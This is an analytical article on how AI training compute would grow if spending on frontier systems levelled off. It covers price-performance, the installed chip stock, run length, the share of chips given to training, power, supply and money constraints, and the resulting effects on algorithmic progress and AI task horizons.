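Training compute would keep growing even if inflation-adjusted yearly spending on the largest systems levelled off (a spending plateau), because each new purchase would still buy more computing than the one before. If running time, utilisation and training's share of the chips stayed fixed, training compute would grow at the same rate as price-performance.

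### Growth from price-performance alone

At a steady growth rate, the time a quantity takes to increase tenfold depends only on its annual growth factor.

| Annual growth factor | Where it comes from | Years to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5x | Training compute since 2010, middle of the range | 1.5 |
| 4.2x | Training compute, 2018–2024 | 1.6 |
| 1.5x | Price-performance of AI chips bought since 2023 | 5.7 |
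| 1.4x | Price-performance, round figure | 6.8 |
| 1.36x | Price-performance of leading AI clusters, 2019–2025 | 7.5 |

The first row uses the range of 4x to 5x a year from Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a study that Google DeepMind commissioned. For chips bought since 2023, the 90 percent interval puts the time needed for a tenfold increase anywhere from 4.5 to 7.5 years.

Training compute grows about 5,500-fold in six years at 4.2x a year, but takes almost 26 years to grow that much at 1.4x a year. If developers kept up the old pace until 2028 and then held their budgets level, they would need until about 2054 to repeat the gain of 2022 to 2028. The speed of leading company clusters, which grew 2.7x a year, would repeat its six-year gain by about 2046.

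This arithmetic treats price-performance as independent of spending, which it probably isn't. If sales stopped growing, chip designers might cut their margins. A cluster's hardware costs 1.7 times as much as its bare chips, so halving chip prices would give a one-time 1.4-fold gain in price-performance, equal to a year of ordinary progress. But designers fund each new generation of chips from sales, so flat sales could mean flat research budgets and slower progress. Physical limits are further off. Epoch AI cites a theoretical analysis that leaves room for at least another 50-fold improvement in AI hardware, enough for about 12 years at 1.4x a year.

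### Why the installed stock keeps growing

Companies keep using old chips after they buy new ones, so their total computing power depends on several years of purchases. Suppose spending doubles every year while price-performance grows 1.4x, and chips last five years. Each year's purchase then adds 2.8 times as much computing as the year before. Call the last year of growth year 0, and count the computing bought in it as 1. The stock at the end of that year is

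1 + 1/2.8 + 1/2.8² + 1/2.8³ + 1/2.8⁴ = 1.55

Almost two thirds of it is less than a year old. Spending then stays level, and purchases grow only 1.4x a year. By year 4, every chip in use dates from year 0 or later, and the stock measured against the latest purchase is

1 + 1/1.4 + 1/1.4² + 1/1.4³ + 1/1.4⁴ = 2.85

The stock has therefore gained 2.85 ÷ 1.55, or 1.8x, on top of the improvement in price-performance.

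| Year | Bought | Retired | Stock at year's end | Growth of stock | Gain beyond price-performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 1.55 | 2.80x | 1.00x |
| 1 | 1.40 | 0.02 | 2.93 | 1.89x | 1.35x |
| 2 | 1.96 | 0.05 | 4.84 | 1.65x | 1.60x |
| 3 | 2.74 | 0.13 | 7.46 | 1.54x | 1.76x |
| 4 | 3.84 | 0.36 | 10.95 | 1.47x | 1.84x |
| 5 | 5.38 | 1.00 | 15.32 | 1.40x | 1.84x |

Retirements stay tiny for the first three years because the chips wearing out were bought when purchases were small. In year 5 the many chips bought in year 0 wear out, and the stock's growth settles at 1.4x a year.

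The gain depends only moderately on the assumptions. It falls to 1.5x if chips last three years and rises to 2.1x if they last eight. If spending had grown 1.7x a year before the plateau instead of doubling, the gain would be 1.7x. Epoch AI also wrote in May 2026, without calculating the gain, that the stock could keep growing for years under level spending and that a slowdown in 2029 need not mean a "wall".

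A company benefits from the larger stock only if it can use old and new chips together. If it trains each model on a new cluster bought with one year's budget, then from the start of the plateau each year's cluster is 1.4 times as fast as the previous year's.

### A larger share for training

Developers could also give more of their chips to the final training run. Epoch AI estimates that a frontier training run uses about 2.5 percent of the world's installed AI computing while it lasts. A run that used all of it could be 40 times as large, but every other user would have to stop.

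A single developer has less computing that it could shift to training runs. By the same estimates, large developers use 60 to 80 percent of their computing to run finished models for customers. Much of the rest goes to experiments, which took most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. Using fewer chips to serve customers reduces revenue, and running fewer experiments slows the search for better methods.

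Epoch AI thought in 2025 that developers could keep training compute growing 5x a year for another one or two years by shifting chips to training, even as growth in their total computing slowed. OpenAI's spending on computing was then growing about 2.2x a year. With price-performance improving 1.4x a year, its total computing would grow 3.1x a year. To keep training compute growing 5x, training's share of the total would have to rise 1.6-fold each year, or 2.6-fold over two years.

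AI training competes with other uses for the same chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) quotes a July 2026 OpenAI announcement that the share of the company's research computing used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months.

### Longer runs and several sites

Training for longer costs no extra chips, but a developer who starts too early is stuck with old hardware and old methods. Suppose a model must be ready by a fixed date, and chips and algorithms together improve at a continuous rate *r*. A run of length *L* then does an amount of useful work proportional to

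*L* × e^(−*rL*)

because each extra month of training also means starting a month earlier with worse technology. This is largest when *L* = 1/*r*. Epoch AI puts hardware progress at 1.35x a year and algorithmic progress at 3x. The sum of their natural logarithms is 1.40, so the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Its 90 percent interval runs from 6.1 to 14.2 months.

If the longest training runs keep getting 1.4x longer each year, they will reach that limit around May 2027. But *AI in 2030* cites reports that frontier runs have settled at about two months, so developers may have stopped lengthening them well before the limit. Lengthening a run from 100 days to 8.6 months would multiply its training compute by 2.6, and lengthening it from two months would multiply it by 4.3.

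A slowdown would raise the limit on the length of training runs. If algorithmic progress fell from 3x to 1.5x a year, the optimal length would double to 17 months. Pilz and colleagues calculated that runs would last 16 months in 2030 if the old trend continued. They considered this longer than optimal, but it would be about right if algorithmic progress slowed that much.

Training one model at several sites removes the limit set by the largest site. Pilz and colleagues cite reports that Google trained Gemini 1.0 and OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 this way. A company with four equal sites could in principle run a job four times as large. This is a way for a developer to use more of its existing chips for one run, so it is not a separate reserve. It works better for generating practice problems and solutions for a model, which needs little communication between sites, than for updating the model, which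 needs a great deal.

| Reserve | Assumed change | Gain | Same as how many years at 1.4x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed stock | Catches up after yearly doubling of spending | 1.8x | 1.8 |
| Share of chips for training | Rises 1.6-fold a year for two years | 2.6x | 2.8 |
| Length of runs | From 100 days to 8.6 months | 2.6x | 2.8 |
| All three | | about 12x | 7.5 |

If developers used all three reserves over the first five years of a plateau, training compute would grow about 2.3x a year during those years and 1.4x a year afterwards. An observer could easily mistake the first stage for a mild slowdown. The more of these reserves developers use up before the plateau, the more abruptly growth will slow when spending stops rising.

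### The projections of 2025 and 2026

Pilz and colleagues extended their trends from Colossus to June 2030. Their first extrapolated row is already due, and Colossus 2 provides the test.

| | Projected, June 2026 | Colossus 2, June 2026 | Projected, June 2027 | Projected, June 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed, FLOP/s | 5 × 10²⁰ | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 1 × 10²¹ | 2 × 10²² |
| AI chips | 300,000 | 440,000 | 500,000 | 2 million |
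| Power | 600 megawatts | 946 megawatts | 1 gigawatt | 9 gigawatts |
| Hardware cost | $14 billion | about $28 billion | $25 billion | $200 billion |

Colossus 2 reached its speed and cost about a year earlier than projected. If that lead lasts, a $200 billion cluster will appear in 2029. One machine is weak evidence for a trend, but the projection has not overestimated growth so far.

AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects baseline growth in compute of 2.2x a year across the whole industry, by multiplying yearly growth of 1.35x in chip efficiency by 1.65x in chip production. It forecast the equivalent of 18 million H100s worldwide by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI later estimated that manufacturers had sold about 20 million. It forecast that yearly spending on AI data centres would reach $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thought spending would approach that rate during 2026, although the two totals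 may not cover the same things.

*AI in 2030* projects that the old pace will continue to the end of the decade, when the largest run would use 10²⁹ operations, 1,000 times as many as the leading models when the paper was written. Its figures imply a limit soon afterwards. If training runs grow 4.5x a year and the world's installed computing grows 2.3x, the largest run would go from using 2.5 percent of that computing to needing all of it in five and a half years. Epoch AI has since estimated that installed computing tripled in 2025. At that rate the limit is nine years away, but installed computing can't triple every year without much higher spending.

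Epoch AI's work on lead times predicts slower growth, because it argues that investors will not raise spending a thousandfold before seeing returns. They will pay for a tenfold increase, wait to see what the resulting models earn, and then decide again. Each round takes longer than the last because larger orders depend on suppliers with longer lead times. Renting a few thousand GPUs takes almost no time. A data centre site costing $10 billion to $30 billion takes two to three years, and investments of around $300 billion require new chip factories, which take four to five years. Epoch AI estimates that every tenfold increase in spending adds about a year to the lead time, which delays a trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to about 2035. Starting from the $15 billion of computing that OpenAI had in 2025, this implies average growth of 1.5x a year instead of 2.2x.

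This estimate is sensitive to how much lead times grow, and the article is not quite consistent about that. One passage gives the increase as eight months instead of a year, with four months as a possibility. Builders can also beat the usual times. xAI finished the first part of Colossus in 122 days. Stargate Abilene fits the estimate better, at a little over two years from the start of construction to about a gigawatt.

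These projections conflict less than they seem to, because they measure different things. The compute used for a training run can grow faster than its developer's total compute if the run takes a larger share of that total. Similarly, a developer's compute can grow faster than the industry's if the developer outbids other users. Neither can keep growing faster than the total once its share is close to 100 percent.

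### Power, chips or money

Pilz and colleagues expected power to be the main constraint. Nine gigawatts is the output of about nine nuclear reactors, and in early 2025 no public report described a data centre campus above one gigawatt. By November 2026, New Carlisle had exceeded one gigawatt.

Power is hard to get quickly, but it makes up a small part of the cost of AI. In the earlier example of a $50 billion cluster, electricity accounted for $0.7 billion of the $15.2 billion yearly rent, so tripling the price of electricity would raise the rent by only 9 percent. Companies can therefore afford expensive alternatives to a grid connection, such as gas turbines on site or solar panels with batteries. They can also split a training run across several sites. A power shortage would probably delay growth in computing by a year or two instead of ending it.

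Money also becomes a constraint on the nine-gigawatt site at about the same time. At $38 million per megawatt, the site would cost $342 billion including its buildings, well above Amazon's total planned capital spending for 2026. Pilz and colleagues estimate $290 billion, with $200 billion for hardware and $90 billion for the facility.

Chip supply looks sufficient for one such cluster. Pilz and colleagues put production in 2030 at between 7.4 million and 144 million AI chips a year, so a cluster of two million would take between 1 and 27 percent of that year's output. The range is wide because they combined two estimates of current production with growth rates of 1.3x and 2x a year. Supply is a tighter limit on the industry as a whole. Epoch AI found that the bottlenecks in 2025 were high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins memory and processors into one unit, rather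 than the processors themselves. Manufacturers can expand packaging faster than they can build a new chip factory, so another part of the supply chain may soon become the bottleneck.

When chip supply is limited, part of any increase in spending goes to higher prices. Suppose buyers double their budgets, but factories make only 1.65 times as many chips, each 1.35 times as fast. Total computing power grows 2.2x, so performance per dollar rises only 1.1x instead of 1.35x. The 30 percent rise in GPU rental prices in 2026 suggests that something like this was happening. If spending stopped rising, factories would catch up with demand and prices would fall, giving buyers another one-time gain in the first years.

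Over several years, money is a harder limit than the supply of chips. Buyers noticed the chip shortage in 2026, but suppliers can build factories in four or five years. Epoch AI calculated that once the leading developers use most of the world's AI chips, the industry's capital spending would have to more than double every year for their computing to grow 4x a year. Even if spending only doubled each year from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $8 trillion in 2030, about 7 percent of current annual world output. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI itself speeds up economic growth dramatically.

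Power would remain a problem even after spending levelled off. Energy efficiency in the leading clusters improved 1.34x a year, only slightly slower than price-performance, so each year's purchase on a level budget would need about 4 percent more power than the last. But in the example with a five-year chip life, most of the existing hardware would be recent enough to stay in use as new hardware was added, so the power needed by the whole stock would rise 2.9-fold in the first four years of the plateau. Utilities that expected demand to level off with spending would be badly short of capacity.

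### Three paths to 2035

The next table shows three paths for a developer that doubles its hardware spending every year until it reaches $100 billion in 2028. On the first path, spending then grows 1.5x a year, the average implied by Epoch AI's work on lead times. On the second, it stays level. On the third, it falls by half in 2029 and stays there. Price-performance grows 1.4x a year throughout, and chips last five years.

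| | Continued growth | Plateau | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware spending in 2035 | $1.7 trillion | $100 billion | $50 billion |
| Computing bought in 2035, compared with 2028 | 180x | 11x | 5.3x |
| Installed stock in 2035, compared with 2028 | 217x | 19x | 9.7x |
| Yearly growth of the stock | 2.2x | 1.5x | 1.4x |
| Training compute if share and run length also rise 2.6-fold each | 1,500x | 130x | 66x |
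| Yearly growth of that training compute | 2.8x | 2.0x | 1.8x |

At the old rate of 4.2x a year, training compute would have grown about 23,000-fold over these seven years. It grows far less on all three paths, even the one where spending rises to $1.7 trillion. If a single developer's spending kept doubling instead, it would reach $12.8 trillion in 2035, more than a tenth of current world output.

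The stock of compute would end up half as large under the fall as under the plateau. Halving the budget for good loses two years of price-performance growth, because price-performance roughly doubles in two years at 1.4x a year. The stock would still grow 1.4x in 2029, since even half the budget would buy far more compute than the developer would lose by retiring the few old chips due that year. To shrink the stock in 2029, the developer would have to cut spending by about 99 percent or switch off working chips.

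The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that companies may sharply reduce investment if it fails to bring in revenue. A developer that stopped paying for rented chips could lose them, but another company could then rent them cheaply. The largest training run might therefore shrink for a year or two while the world's stock of computing kept growing. The last two rows of the table assume that developers will not have lengthened their runs and moved chips to training by 2028. If they have, the stock's growth rate is the better guide.

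### Slower compute and slower algorithms

Capabilities also improve through better algorithms, which get more out of the same computing. If algorithms kept improving 3x a year even after spending leveled off, progress in capabilities would slow much less. But researchers need computing to find better algorithms, so algorithmic progress may slow along with the growth in computing.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimated the combined effect using the time horizon defined by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A system's time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that it completes half the time. Time horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

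In their model, the horizon depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Efficiency improves through experiments, which need computing, and each improvement makes the next harder to find. After a transition, its growth rate settles at a fixed multiple of the growth rate of experimental compute. If training and experiments each keep a constant share of research computing, then

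growth rate of horizon = constant × growth rate of research compute

with both rates measured in logarithms. Halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the horizon. For OpenAI the constant was close to one. If its research compute grew only 1.4x a year, the horizon would double about every two years instead of every seven months.

Whitfill and colleagues applied the model to OpenAI's spending forecast, in which growth slows from about 2028. AI that completes month-long tasks with 50 percent reliability then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 percent reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them happens after spending growth slows.

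They checked one part of the model on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in training compute but share the same algorithms. The results fitted a straight line on logarithmic scales well, though they flattened slightly at the top. If that flattening is real, the delays grow, and AI would manage week-long tasks at 50 percent reliability seven years late instead of two. Adding human researchers to the model changes the result less, since halving compute growth would still lower horizon growth by about 45 percent.

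The weak point is the assumption that computing, not researchers' time, limits algorithmic progress. The history of algorithms partly supports this assumption. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88 percent of its extrapolated efficiency gains, measured in logarithms, to two changes that help more at larger scale: the switch from the LSTM, an older type of neural network, to the transformer, and a better balance between model size and training data. If a method saves half the computing on a small run and nine tenths on a large one, its measured benefit grows from twofold to tenfold as budgets rise, without any new invention. This kind of progress stops when budgets stop rising.

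Data on AI companies are consistent with either a mild slowdown or a severe one. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) used figures from four leading AI firms between 2014 and 2024. Researchers can readily replace computing in its basic model, but can hardly replace it at all in a second model, where experiments must grow along with the largest AI models. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) catalogued innovations used in open models and found that some took a great deal of computing to develop, often because researchers had to train large models to test them.

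AI systems that do research could also replace part of the lost growth. Cunningham and colleagues calculated how much these systems would have to help for progress to accelerate with no growth in computing or staff. They measured capabilities by Epoch AI's index, on which a 1 percent gain in algorithmic efficiency adds about 0.065 points, and assumed that research effort and algorithmic efficiency had grown at the same rate. Each extra point would then have to raise research productivity by about 15 percent (1 ÷ 0.065). They roughly estimate that each point has raised it by 9 percent since coding agents arrived.

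At 9 percent, a gain in algorithms leads to a second gain 0.09 × 6.5, or 0.59, times as large, then a third 0.59 times as large as the second, and so on. Together the gains add up to about 2.4 times the first, so AI research would amplify growth from other sources but could not replace it, and a plateau in spending would still slow progress. Cunningham and colleagues stress that the estimate is very uncertain and has been rising. Above 15 percent, progress could accelerate even with a fixed supply of computing, at least until another bottleneck limited it, and the date at which spending levels off would matter much less.
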